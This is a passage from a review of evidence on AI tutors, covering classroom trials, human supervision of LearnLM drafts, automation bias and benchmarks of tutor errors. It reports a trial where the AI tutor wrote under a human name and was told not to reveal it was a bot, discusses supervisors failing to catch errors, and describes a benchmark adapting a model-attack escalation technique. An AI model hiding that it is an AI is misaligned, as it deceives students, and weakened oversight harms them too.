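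Other university trials have not found the same harm. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports no significant differences in performance, interest or confidence between students with and without an AI tutor in an introductory marketing course. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam from a textbook. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first, the opposite of what we would expect if the tutor simply displaced other ways of studying. But the experiment covered a single study session, so it could not show whether students would gradually give up office hours over a semester.

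### Where longer use went better

The most favourable recent school trial lasted only four weeks. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with students in England who were preparing for GCSEs, the national exams usually taken at 16. The students revised a science topic that their teachers had already taught. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to one 30-minute Medly activity a week, while the others spent the same time revising however they liked.

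Students assigned to Medly scored 13.95 out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the others, a difference of 0.33 SD. Both groups had equal revision time, so Medly replaced ordinary revision rather than adding to it. The result does not show whether the AI dialogue was responsible, because Medly also chose the questions and marked answers by the exam board's criteria, while some of the comparison students may have done little more than reread their notes.

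Dropout is the trial's main weakness. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the second, and dropout was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). If the comparison students who left would have done especially well, for instance, the published difference is too large. The test also closely followed the topic students had revised. An AI system marked it, and the class teacher checked the marks and could change them. Harrison and colleagues therefore call their findings preliminary.

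Oreopoulos and Low cite an encouraging result from Ghana. Students in eleven schools used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in two sessions a week at school and gained about 0.36 SD. Like Medly's users, they had fixed times for using the tutor, although the Stanford study shows that a timetable alone does not guarantee use.

Teachers were more directly involved with Goblins, a mathematics website whose AI tutor can type, talk and draw on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in the 2025–26 school year, and their teachers decided which problems to assign. Barshay reported that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. This is only a correlation, and keener students may have solved more problems. Some teachers gave Goblins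 to struggling students, and others gave it to whole classes.

The usage figures for Goblins are more informative than its test scores. Half the students did at least two problems a week, a far higher share than the roughly 5% who use educational software as directed, by a common rule of thumb. Jing Liu, who led both this study and the Maryland trial, suspects that students liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher, but teachers' assignments may explain the usage equally well. Two problems a week is still not much, and only 6% of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

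A trial led by Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, increased practice without a teacher choosing the problems. Close to 800 high-school students in Taiwan took a five-month online course in Python programming. All used the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. Half received problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, a separate algorithm chose each new problem based on their earlier answers, their revisions to their code and the quality of their conversations with the tutor. The algorithm served as the outer loop, as in VanLehn's scripted systems, while a language model handled the conversation.

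AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that students in the personalised group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group on a handwritten exam taken without AI. They also practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. The researchers attribute the higher scores mainly to this greater engagement.

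The experiment shows that a better choice of problems can make students work longer and learn more. It did not test whether the AI tutor was better than no tutor, because both groups had it. The participants had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and many were highly motivated. Chung's team equated the gain of 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, but Chung acknowledged that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", so the SD figure is the one to compare with other trials.

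### Separating the explanations

None of these studies tests all the explanations for a disappointing result. The table shows what evidence each study provides about them and what role teachers or other adults played.

| Study | Does the tutor teach badly? | Do students leave it unused? | Does it displace something better? | What adults did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Cannot tell; no group had the same practice without the tutor | Yes, most of the time | Probably not; the programme replaced other remedial work and scores rose slightly | Led small groups every day |
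| AI reading tutor, Stanford study | Cannot tell; children barely used it | Yes | Cannot tell | Set aside time for it |
| AI assistant, Maryland | Cannot tell; too few students used it | Yes, about 85% never did | Possibly, but what it displaced is unclear | Taught the courses and gave the grades |
| Medly, England | Probably not, though the effect of the AI dialogue is unknown | Cannot tell from the test results | Probably not; it replaced ordinary revision and students scored higher | Taught the topic beforehand and checked the marks |
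| Goblins, Arizona | Cannot tell; students were not assigned by chance | Half solved two problems a week | Cannot tell | Chose who used it and which problems they did |
| Personalised problem order, Taiwan | Cannot tell; both groups had the tutor | Personalisation increased practice time | Cannot tell | Set the exam and designed the course |

A clearer test would have two groups use the same practice software for the same amount of time over a school year, one with the AI tutor and one without. The researchers would also need to record what both groups did outside those sessions. If students used the tutor regularly and still learned no more than the other group, the likely problem would be its teaching.

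Most of these settings still had a teacher, so the trials did not test a fully autonomous tutor. But the teachers often did something other than check the AI. In Tennessee, no teacher approved Khanmigo's replies before students read them. The adults provided a room, a time and a reason to work. Making a tutor more accurate, transparent or private would not automatically provide these.

Without such structure, students may use the software far less. The students in Tennessee averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week, while the median American user of Khan Academy logs a few hours a year, according to research that Oreopoulos and Low cite.

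## What do human supervisors add?

In most of these longer trials, the adults kept students working and left the AI tutor's messages alone. In a British trial, people instead read every message before the student saw it and could change anything they disliked.

### Checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial that Google and the online mathematics platform Eedi ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15. It took place at five secondary schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025. Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help if they got a unit's first question wrong. For 91 students, the help was a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that wrong answer. The other 74 entered a text chat with a tutor. For each session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor worked alone or checked messages drafted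 by Google's LearnLM.

All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had more than a decade's experience. They did both jobs during the same class periods. When supervising LearnLM, they had to revise each draft until they would be satisfied to send it themselves.

They sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, and edited or rewrote the other 926. Many changes were small, such as deleting an emoji, and the median change was 59 characters. The researchers sorted the edits by their main purpose:

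| Purpose of the edit | Share of edits | Share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the pace, usually to let a student move on | 44.3% | about 11% |
| Making facts or context clearer | 33.6% | about 9% |
| Changing the tone or persona | 19.5% | about 5% |

With an approval rate of 74.4% and about eight turns in a typical session, tutors changed roughly two messages per session. The approval rate is therefore not the share of sessions that would have gone the same way without a tutor.

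The tutors' contribution is clearest in their edits to pacing. LearnLM often asked students to explain an answer they had already got right. This is sound teaching practice, but one tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Tutors then overrode the draft and let the students stop. Some of this work might not need a person, because LearnLM's instructions were ambiguous. It was supposed to end the session once a student had the right answer, but it was also allowed to "dig deeper" in case the student was guessing. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the edits, although someone would still have to decide when a particular student should stop.

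Tutors also supplied context that LearnLM lacked. One liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier sessions. A learner model that carried over between sessions could provide that information, with some loss of privacy.

### What students learned

The researchers measured whether students corrected their mistake, whether they answered any later question in the unit correctly, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. The last measure matters most because it involved a new topic and students answered without help. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which contain the true rate with 95% probability under the researchers' statistical model.

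| Result after a first mistake | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question correct on the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any later question in the unit correct | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| First question of the next unit correct | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

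Supervised LearnLM and human tutors both clearly beat written hints at helping students correct a mistake. On the next topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with supervised LearnLM than after one with a human tutor, but the interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but leaves about a 6% chance that it wasn't.

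Even that may overstate the certainty of the result. The comparison uses 704 sessions, but the tutoring group had only 74 students, so many of them appear repeatedly. The regressions adjust for each student's earlier performance but do not appear to account for the similarity between results from the same student. If they leave this out, the true interval is wider. The test was also short-term, since it counted only students who went on to the next unit the same day.

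### What the trial cannot show

The trial compared a human tutor with a human tutor plus LearnLM, so it can show what LearnLM added. It can't show how much the tutor's edits contributed, because no group received LearnLM's drafts directly. The edits might have made a large difference to learning or hardly any, and some could have reduced it. For example, letting a frustrated student go may keep that student willing to come back, but it also removes a question that might have exposed a lucky guess.

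An unsupervised group would also have needed a different introduction to its tutor. Students knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same whether or not they did. LearnLM wrote under a human name and was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. Students may try harder for someone they believe is a person, and a fully autonomous tutor could not honestly let them believe that.

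The trial's safety result is also easy to misread. The researchers report five factual errors and no harmful messages among 3,617 drafts, and in their discussion they describe a review of "the drafted messages". But in their methods and appendix, they describe searching only the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first classified those drafts, and the researchers refined the categories. Two expert tutors then compared each original message with its edited version and flagged anything false or harmful. The researchers describe no second check of the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged.

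The five errors are therefore the ones that the supervising tutors caught and corrected. Tutors also read every message they approved, but they did so while teaching live and often while managing other chats, so the number of errors they missed is unknown. If they caught only one error in five, the true total would be 25, or 0.7% of drafts. For the same reason, the finding of no harmful messages covers the 926 drafts that were changed and relies on the tutors' live judgement for the rest.

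Most of the errors were failures to follow the conversation. In one, LearnLM told a student who had chosen "impossible" that they had chosen "certain". Another was a stray Chinese word, and only one was classed as a mathematical error. LearnLM achieved this low rate in favourable conditions, because the platform gave it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The researchers say the trial is limited evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where questions rarely have one right answer.

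### People who keep students working

Other trials added a person whose main job was to help the student, with little or no checking of the software. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports the two trials of an AI reading tutor in which nearly half of the children working independently never opened it. Another 120 children met with a human tutor in groups of two to five. The human tutors checked in with the children for about ten minutes, supervised 15 minutes on the software, and ended with a few minutes of reflection, but did not teach reading. Children in the independent group were supposed to use the software for the full 30 minutes.

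The children with human tutors used the software more, even though they had less time set aside for it. They used it for about one minute more a week in one district and 4.4 minutes more in the other, and read 71% and 80% more stories, respectively. But use was very low to begin with, so the extra practice over the whole programme came to only about 22 minutes in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. Reading scores did not improve in either district.

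The increase was larger in the second district, where the human tutors were middle-school students who did well in English. This suggests that someone can encourage a child to practise without being able to judge whether the software teaches well. It doesn't show that young tutors are better, because the programmes differed in other ways, such as whether they took place after school or during the school day.

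The National Student Support Accelerator cites these trials and the LearnLM trial in its brief, and concludes that oversight improves engagement and keeps teaching aligned with the curriculum, but does not by itself produce enough practice to raise achievement. Langreo shortened this to "helps engagement, but not achievement", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the reading trials, the adults and older students provided company and encouragement, which is different from overseeing what the AI wrote. The children also practised so little that even an excellent tutor would probably not have changed their scores. The LearnLM trial can't show whether oversight raises achievement either, because it had no unsupervised group.

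Studies with more regular practice report more favourable results, though their designs are weaker. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared students who had human tutors alongside mathematics software with students who had only the software. Students with human tutors used the software more and made more progress in it, and lower-achieving students may have benefited more. None of the paper's three studies assigned students at random.

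In *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (2025), Gurung, Lin and colleagues followed students for a year, matching those who had remote human tutors with similar students who did not. According to the 2026 follow-up by Gurung and colleagues, the students with human tutors progressed an extra 0.36 of a grade level within the software. Their state test scores were not significantly higher overall, but those who had started one standard deviation (SD) below average gained an extra 0.15 SD. This partly contradicts the claim of "not achievement", at least for students who were behind.

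The 2026 study divided the human tutors' time according to that result. It took place at an American middle school where students practised on IXL, a mathematics website that adapts questions to their answers. They used IXL without human tutors in the autumn, then university students tutored them by video twice a week in the spring. For students below the median for their grade, a tutor visited each one unprompted for about seven and a half minutes per session. Students above the median shared one tutor among about ten and had to ask for help.

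The 287 students near the median spent 25% more time on IXL and reached the required level in 36% more skills. Their growth on a standardised test rose from roughly 1.3 times the national norm to about twice the norm. In the full sample the improvement in test growth was smaller and not statistically significant.

No group continued without tutors in the spring, so anything else that changed between the terms could have contributed. The average scores also suggest that the benefit was uneven. Fifth-graders gained 13 points, compared with a typical 4, and eighth-graders gained 7, compared with a typical 3, but sixth- and seventh-graders gained about what the norms predict. Tutoring should have raised scores in those two grades as well, unless their tutors or teachers worked differently.

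Most of the improvement in test growth came from students whose tutors approached them. Students who had to ask for help practised more, but their test growth changed little. This fits the concern that a tutor on call does less for students who don't ask. However, Gurung and colleagues found no significant difference between the two arrangements when they compared students just above and just below the median.

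In all of these studies, human support led students to practise more. The results on achievement are less consistent. The most likely explanation is that human support raises scores when students practise enough for it to matter, particularly if they are behind. None of the studies tested whether checking the AI's messages improves learning.

### When AI advises the tutor

An earlier experiment reversed the roles, with a person writing to the student and the AI offering advice. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 783 tutors at an American online tutoring company a button they could press during a chat to get three suggested replies. Tutors could edit, replace or ignore the suggestions. The 1,013 students, in grades three to six at schools serving many low-income families, never dealt with the AI directly.

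Over about seven weeks, students whose tutors had the button passed 66% of the short tests at the end of each lesson, compared with 62% for other students. The difference was larger among tutors the company had rated poorly, whose students passed 65% with the button and 56% without it. Tutors with the button asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise. They seem to have used it in under a third of sessions, since having access to it raised the pass rate by 4 points, while using it raised the rate by an estimated 14.

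The benefit did not appear in the end-of-year mathematics test. The researchers had planned to judge the tool by that test, but students switched between tutors with and without it, so few had much exposure. The researchers used the lesson tests instead, which are closer to the teaching and easier to improve. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might raise end-of-year scores by only 0.024 SD.

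The experiment also shows that much depends on the supervisor. Beforehand, the company's tutors often sent students stock phrases such as "Please try again." A tutor who teaches like that could make a good AI draft worse. But some tutors improved the AI's suggestions by simplifying those they found "too smart" for the child's age. The LearnLM trial used experienced teachers, so its approval rate is weak evidence of what less skilled supervisors would approve.

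### The cost of a supervisor

Having a human tutor check every message an AI tutor writes saves little money compared with having the human teach alone. After the LearnLM trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played students. On average, a tutor could handle 2.3 chats at once when working alone and 3.5 when supervising LearnLM. But supervised sessions took longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the number of sessions per hour rose only from about 35 to 41.

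At the average British rate for an online tutor, £35.29 an hour, the cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86. LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny of that, and the tutor's time made up more than 99%. A supervisor who must approve everything therefore keeps AI tutoring nearly as expensive as human tutoring. These figures come from a handful of tutors in a role play and leave out the cost of the platform, but even large errors would not change the conclusion.

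Supervision costs less per student when the supervisor doesn't have to approve messages, because one person can look after more students. Even so, Thomas and colleagues aimed to keep their combination of people and software at about $700 per student per year, compared with about $15 for the Khanmigo licence in Tennessee.

### Whether supervisors keep paying attention

If three-quarters of drafts need no change, a busy tutor may start approving them without reading carefully. Supervisors in the LearnLM trial caught an error about once in every 720 drafts, or once in roughly 90 sessions, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

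The best evidence on how well supervisors check an AI tutor's drafts would come from planting mistakes in the drafts and counting how many the supervisors catch. None of the teaching studies here did that. The LearnLM study reports an overall approval rate, but not whether it rose during the seven weeks. A rise could have meant that the human tutors were paying less attention or that they were learning what to expect. Their comfort with AI tools did rise, from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. But they changed a quarter of the drafts, often for reasons specific to the student, so they were not approving everything blindly.

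Other research looks at written feedback, which teachers have more time to check than a live chat. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, 2026) analysed 1,349 pieces of AI feedback that 117 teachers had edited. Teachers often shortened the feedback substantially, but they differed markedly in how they revised it, so the protection a student gets may depend on which teacher is checking. Because the analysis covers edited feedback, it cannot show how many mistakes teachers let through.

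In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received a feedback message written by an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model. They recognised the model's messages only 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three options, and their guesses were related to the message's length, not its quality. Recognising who wrote a message differs from judging its quality, however, and when the trainees revised their own work, they took up better feedback more readily, whoever they thought had written it.

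Some teachers also like supervising AI. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary school teachers who tried AI grading described supervising it as a chance to personalise their comments to students. Their students helped supervise it too. Many questioned their grades, especially when a low score came with warm comments, and the teacher then stepped in to explain. But students can question only what looks wrong to them, and they are less likely to notice a mistake when a tutor explains an unfamiliar idea fluently.

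Evidence from other fields is less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount signs that it is wrong. Researchers have found this bias in aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The tutors who supervised LearnLM were responsible for each message they sent, which may have kept them careful. A teacher who glances at a dashboard of thirty chats has less reason to feel responsible for any one of them.

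Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervision can also make supervisors less effective. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI system's actions stop paying close attention, and cite research suggesting that people lose skills they no longer practise. Their argument draws mainly on work on automation and AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, but tutoring messages are much shorter and easier to read. In the LearnLM trial, three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned new ways of questioning students from the drafts, though they had also taught without LearnLM during those seven weeks. A new teacher who had mostly approved drafts might never develop the judgement that made these tutors useful.

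### Approval without understanding

Even an attentive supervisor may approve a message without being able to judge it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing about an AI system's output can still satisfy a rule requiring human approval. His examples come from software development and are illustrations, not controlled evidence. But he cites experiments in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. People judged better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

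In mathematics, a supervising tutor can often compare LearnLM's draft with a stored solution and see at once that, for example, the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 3. But deciding whether a student needs another question or a rest depends on the conversation so far, and a tutor with three or four chats open may have read only the last line.

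## How often are AI tutors wrong or unsafe?

The human tutors who checked LearnLM's messages caught only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But a correct reply can still fail a student. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. A tutor that replies "No, x = 5" and shows the working is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to work out. A better reply would ask the student to put 2 into the equation and check.

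An AI tutor's error rate depends on which failures researchers count. A tutor can state something false, mark a right answer wrong, misjudge why a student went wrong, give the answer away, or agree with a student who is mistaken. It can also miss signs of distress, produce unsuitable content, or behave worse as a conversation goes on. Most measurements of these failures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or conversations that researchers give to several models. People sometimes mark the replies, but more often another language model does.

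### False statements and wrong marks

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *EduGuard*, compared seven programming tutors on 600 questions that instructors and teaching assistants had written for introductory courses. Three graduate teaching assistants rated the replies without knowing which tutor had produced each one. Four of the seven show the pattern:

| Tutor | Correct replies | Claims without support in the course material | Gave away too much when only hints were allowed |
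|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a tutoring prompt | 84.2% | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 82.5% | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with course material to consult | 84.8% | 10.8% | 31.2% |
| EduGuard, also running on Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

EduGuard finds relevant passages in the course material and decides what kind of help to give, such as a hint or a correction. It then drafts a reply and splits it into separate claims, and a second model checks each claim against the passages. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, EduGuard rewrites the reply once. If the second draft also fails, it offers guidance instead of a direct answer. Without the checking model, the share of unsupported claims doubled to 10.0%.

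The researchers count any claim that the course notes don't support as a "hallucination", even if it is true. The column for correct replies is closer to an ordinary error rate, and by that measure even EduGuard was wrong about one time in ten. Both underlying models are small and old (the GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024), so these rates are a poor guide to current leading models. The comparison between tutors is more useful, because it shows that automatic checks made the same small model more accurate.

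The checks also interfered with good replies. When the researchers lowered the limit on unsupported claims from 20% to 10%, the share of such claims fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, but the share of acceptable replies that EduGuard needlessly refused or rewrote rose from 9.7% to 18.6%. A supervisor could release a good reply that the software had blocked, but without one, the student gets less help.

AI tutors make more errors on harder material. *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days* tested two open-weights models on five problems from a graduate mathematics exam, five times each. Another language model marked the answers. The older model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 47%, and the newer one, Qwen3-32B, scored 67%. In one problem, a model found a formula for an integral over the whole number line and applied it to an integral from 0 to 1, where the right answer was half as large. A student new to the topic would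 have little reason to suspect the formula. When a second program read the notes and warned about such conditions, the newer model's score rose to between 85% and 90%. Five problems are too few to give a precise error rate, but the gap between the two models suggests that figures for false statements go out of date quickly.

*SafeTutors* supports this. The researchers wrote questions intended to provoke bad tutoring, and three language models judged the replies by majority vote. In physics, the judges found false, misleading or one-sided information in 47% to 93% of replies from ten open-weights models, most released in 2024 or earlier, but in only 4% of replies from GPT-5-mini.

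Marking a right answer wrong may do more damage than an ordinary false statement, because the student may abandon correct reasoning. StudentBench provides some indirect evidence of how often this happens. Its AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and students could click a button to dispute an answer. Northcutt and colleagues report the highest dispute rate for GPT-5.4 mini, whose students disputed about 11% of the Quantitative problems they had answered.

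Nobody verified that the disputed answers were wrong. A confident student might dispute a correct answer key, and a trusting one might accept a faulty key, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 11%. Still, the disputes probably reflect quality to some extent. Expert tutors compared the AI tutors' practice problems on several criteria, including the accuracy of the answer keys, and the AI tutors they preferred tended to receive fewer disputes. As a group, the AI tutors still raised scores about as much as human tutors did, so a good average result doesn't rule out faulty answer keys.

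### Misjudging the student's mistake

An AI tutor that can solve a problem can recognise a wrong answer, but it may not be able to identify the mistake behind it, because several different errors can produce the same answer. In one dialogue from a benchmark of maths tutoring, a student says that 5 times 6 is 50. The student might have multiplied by 10, mistyped the answer or guessed. Being able to calculate that the answer is 30 doesn't help the tutor work out which of these happened, and each calls for a different reply.

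That dialogue comes from *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024), one of the few studies that measured human tutors in the same way as AI tutors. Four trained annotators rated replies to 192 maths dialogues in which a student had made a mistake or was confused. The table gives the share of replies that met each standard:

| Tutor | Made clear there was a mistake | Showed where it was | Gave correct, relevant guidance | Did not reveal the answer |
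|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human (60 dialogues) | 43% | 17% | 12% | 80% |
| Expert human | 76% | 63% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 84% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94% | 84% | 77% | 81% |
| Phi-3, a small model | 29% | 26% | 18% | 74% |

The better models in this 2024 study were therefore already more explicit about mistakes than expert human tutors. The experts may have noticed more than three quarters of the mistakes, though, because the annotators could judge only what a tutor wrote. An expert who replies "24 × 10 = ?" may have seen what went wrong and chosen not to mention it. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science and didn't need teaching experience. In 132 of the dialogues, the "student" was also a language model, whose mistakes may differ from a child's.

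Pointing out a mistake is also easier than finding its cause. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) includes a student who has difficulty understanding language. He reads "5 times more" as an instruction to add and writes 10. In the case study behind this example, using simpler words such as "double" and "triple" worked. All eleven models in the benchmark missed this approach and instead corrected the answer, explained multiplication or asked the student why he had added.

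*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of adaptation with 1,490 examples from high-school and college-preparatory courses. Human experts wrote criteria for each example. Scale Labs reports that the best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.7%. On average, the models scored 47.3% at adapting an explanation to a student's confusion, their weakest area, and 52.6% at assessing students' work and giving feedback. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of five models had scored below 50%. The results show that models still had weaknesses, but not how often those weaknesses appear in ordinary tutoring.

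Other benchmarks support the distinction between solving problems and teaching. *MathTutorBench* (2025) found a trade-off among mathematical expertise, understanding of the student and quality of teaching. Hazra and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5, one ten times larger than the other, across 33 combinations of subject and type of harm. The larger version did better on 17, worse on 14 and the same on two, so the increase in size barely helped overall.

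AI tutors often fail to ask questions when the reason for a student's mistake is unclear. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev et al., 2026) tested eight AI tutors, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school maths problems, with a language model playing the student. All eight were weakest at asking the student to clarify an unclear message and at using questions to lead the student to an answer.

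### Giving away the answer

In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its replies, compared with about 9% for expert human tutors. Some models revealed it much less often, including Claude Sonnet at about 5%, so this fault is avoidable in language models.

Bigger models still make tutoring mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) asked three models what a tutor should do next in 75 situations from a scripted tutoring system. GPT-4o followed instructions reliably but tended to give feedback that was too direct. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, received higher ratings for sound teaching but often failed to follow instructions.

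The rate also depends on the subject and on how hard students press. With the provocative questions in *SafeTutors*, Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 37.9% of its chemistry replies, while the models that did so least often gave it away in 14% to 16%. Ordinary students also asked Khanmigo for the answer in many of the messages logged in Tennessee. In the Turkish trial, unrestricted help lowered exam scores.

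EduGuard reduced this failure by deciding what kind of help to give before writing anything. When the researchers removed that step, the rate of giving away too much rose from 9.8% to 27.0%. They also had ten undergraduates solve one task with EduGuard and another with GPT-4o-mini. Scores on tests taken immediately afterwards averaged 81.2% for EduGuard and 74.2% for GPT-4o-mini, but ten students are too few to show that the difference was real.

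A tutor can also help too much without revealing the final answer. *tutormoments preview*, a preliminary report from the AI research institute Ai2, found that models with a simple instruction to act as tutors gave too much support and missed chances to make students think harder. Better prompts improved their performance substantially. In one *TutorCaseBench* case, a quiet student becomes nervous while helping to teach a science lesson. His teacher sat down among the students and spoke only to correct the science. The models instead kept telling him to breathe, speak louder or start with a particular sentence, which left him less room to lead the lesson himself.

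### Agreeing with a student who is wrong

Language models can too readily accept what a user says. In a lesson, this can leave a misconception in place even if every sentence in the reply is true. Hossain and colleagues describe a student who asks whether arrays and linked lists are the same because both store many values. One tutor gave facts about the two structures but never told the student the answer was no. EduGuard named the misconception and explained the difference.

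*SafeTutors* counts accepting a student's claim too readily as a failure, but its main results combine this with four other failures, such as not helping the student compare ideas. On this combined measure, the judges faulted GPT-5-mini in 47% to 71% of single replies and 85% to 92% of longer conversations, depending on the subject. These figures don't show how often GPT-5-mini agreed with a false statement, because they could also include replies that only failed to challenge the student.

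Agreeing with a student can be harmful even when her work is right. In another *TutorCaseBench* case, a student calls herself "stupid" and refuses to give a presentation because she thinks her work is wrong. In the original study, the effective response was to check the work with her and show her that it was accurate. All the models responded that mistakes are acceptable, which was kind but implicitly accepted her false belief about her work.

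### Missing distress and producing unsuitable content

That student comes from one of the 300 published case studies used to build *TutorCaseBench*. Gemini models turned the studies into 923 short dialogues, each ending with the student refusing to work, withdrawing, becoming upset or otherwise making teaching difficult. The AI tutor had to write either its next message or a plan for the following weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted a response as successful if it matched at least one approach that had worked in the case study.

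| Model | Next message | Plan for several weeks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 35.2% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 37.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0% | 19.0% | 31.7% |

Weaker models relied more on stock phrases. Half of Llama 4 Maverick's immediate responses contained "take a deep breath", while each of the three leading models used its most common four-word phrase in only 6% to 9% of its immediate responses. Models also did better at choosing one of four approaches than at thinking of one themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 63.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Showing the models approaches from similar cases improved the immediate responses of ten of the eleven, by an average of 9.9 percentage points, but did not improve the longer plans. Developers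 could therefore fix part of the problem with better reference material.

A failed response isn't necessarily harmful, because an approach the case study never mentioned might also have worked. The main results include no human teachers, so it is also unclear how well a good teacher would score. Twelve university students checked the dialogues and marking criteria against 30 of the source papers and generally found that they matched, though experienced teachers might have been stricter.

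A tutor must first notice that something is wrong, and the benchmark also doesn't test this, because its dialogues describe students' actions and body language in words. In a real chat, a child in distress may type "idk" or nothing at all. Some signs of distress also look like bad behaviour. In the British trial, LearnLM was instructed to end the session if the student was rude. This rule was reasonable because a human tutor, who checked each message, could overrule it. An unsupervised AI tutor that followed it could cut off a student who was rude because they were upset.

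There is less evidence about unsuitable content. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* reports that annotators found nothing offensive in 1,596 replies from humans and models. That is reassuring about routine maths lessons, but the dialogues were about correcting mistakes, so they show little about how a chatbot would respond if a child mentioned self-harm, abuse or sex. A rare failure in those conversations could matter more than hundreds of wrong answers about fractions.

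### Getting worse as the conversation continues

Hazra and colleagues report that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations. These figures cover only one of eleven types of harm, harm in the relationship between student and tutor, which includes encouraging students to trust the AI too much, depend on it or become emotionally attached to it. They don't show that a tutor gets steadily worse at teaching. Averaged over all eleven types, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. False or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

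Rates also rose for newer models. In physics, GPT-5-mini's rate for the relationship category went from 9% in single exchanges to 93% in longer conversations, even though it gave almost no false information in either.

The increase may have little to do with conversation length, because the two sets of conversations differed in other ways. The researchers created the longer ones, which lasted five to eight turns, by adapting a technique for attacking language models. Each message from the simulated student pushes the tutor a little further towards bad behaviour. A fairer test of length would ask a tutor the same question early in one conversation and late in another.

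The other evidence is mixed. *MathTutorBench* found poorer results in longer conversations, though none had more than ten turns. *TutorCaseBench* tried dialogues of four and eight turns as well as the usual six and got consistent results. All of these are short compared with an hour of tutoring. StudentBench collected more than 175,000 messages from a little over 2,000 sessions with AI tutors, or about 80 per session, so conversations this short leave most of a real lesson untested.

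### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The top scores in *TutorBench* and *TutorCaseBench* are almost identical, at 55.7% and 55.8%, but this is a coincidence. The first is a score on a weighted list of criteria, for questions that researchers kept because models found them hard. The second is the share of responses that matched at least one documented approach. The other studies differ just as much:

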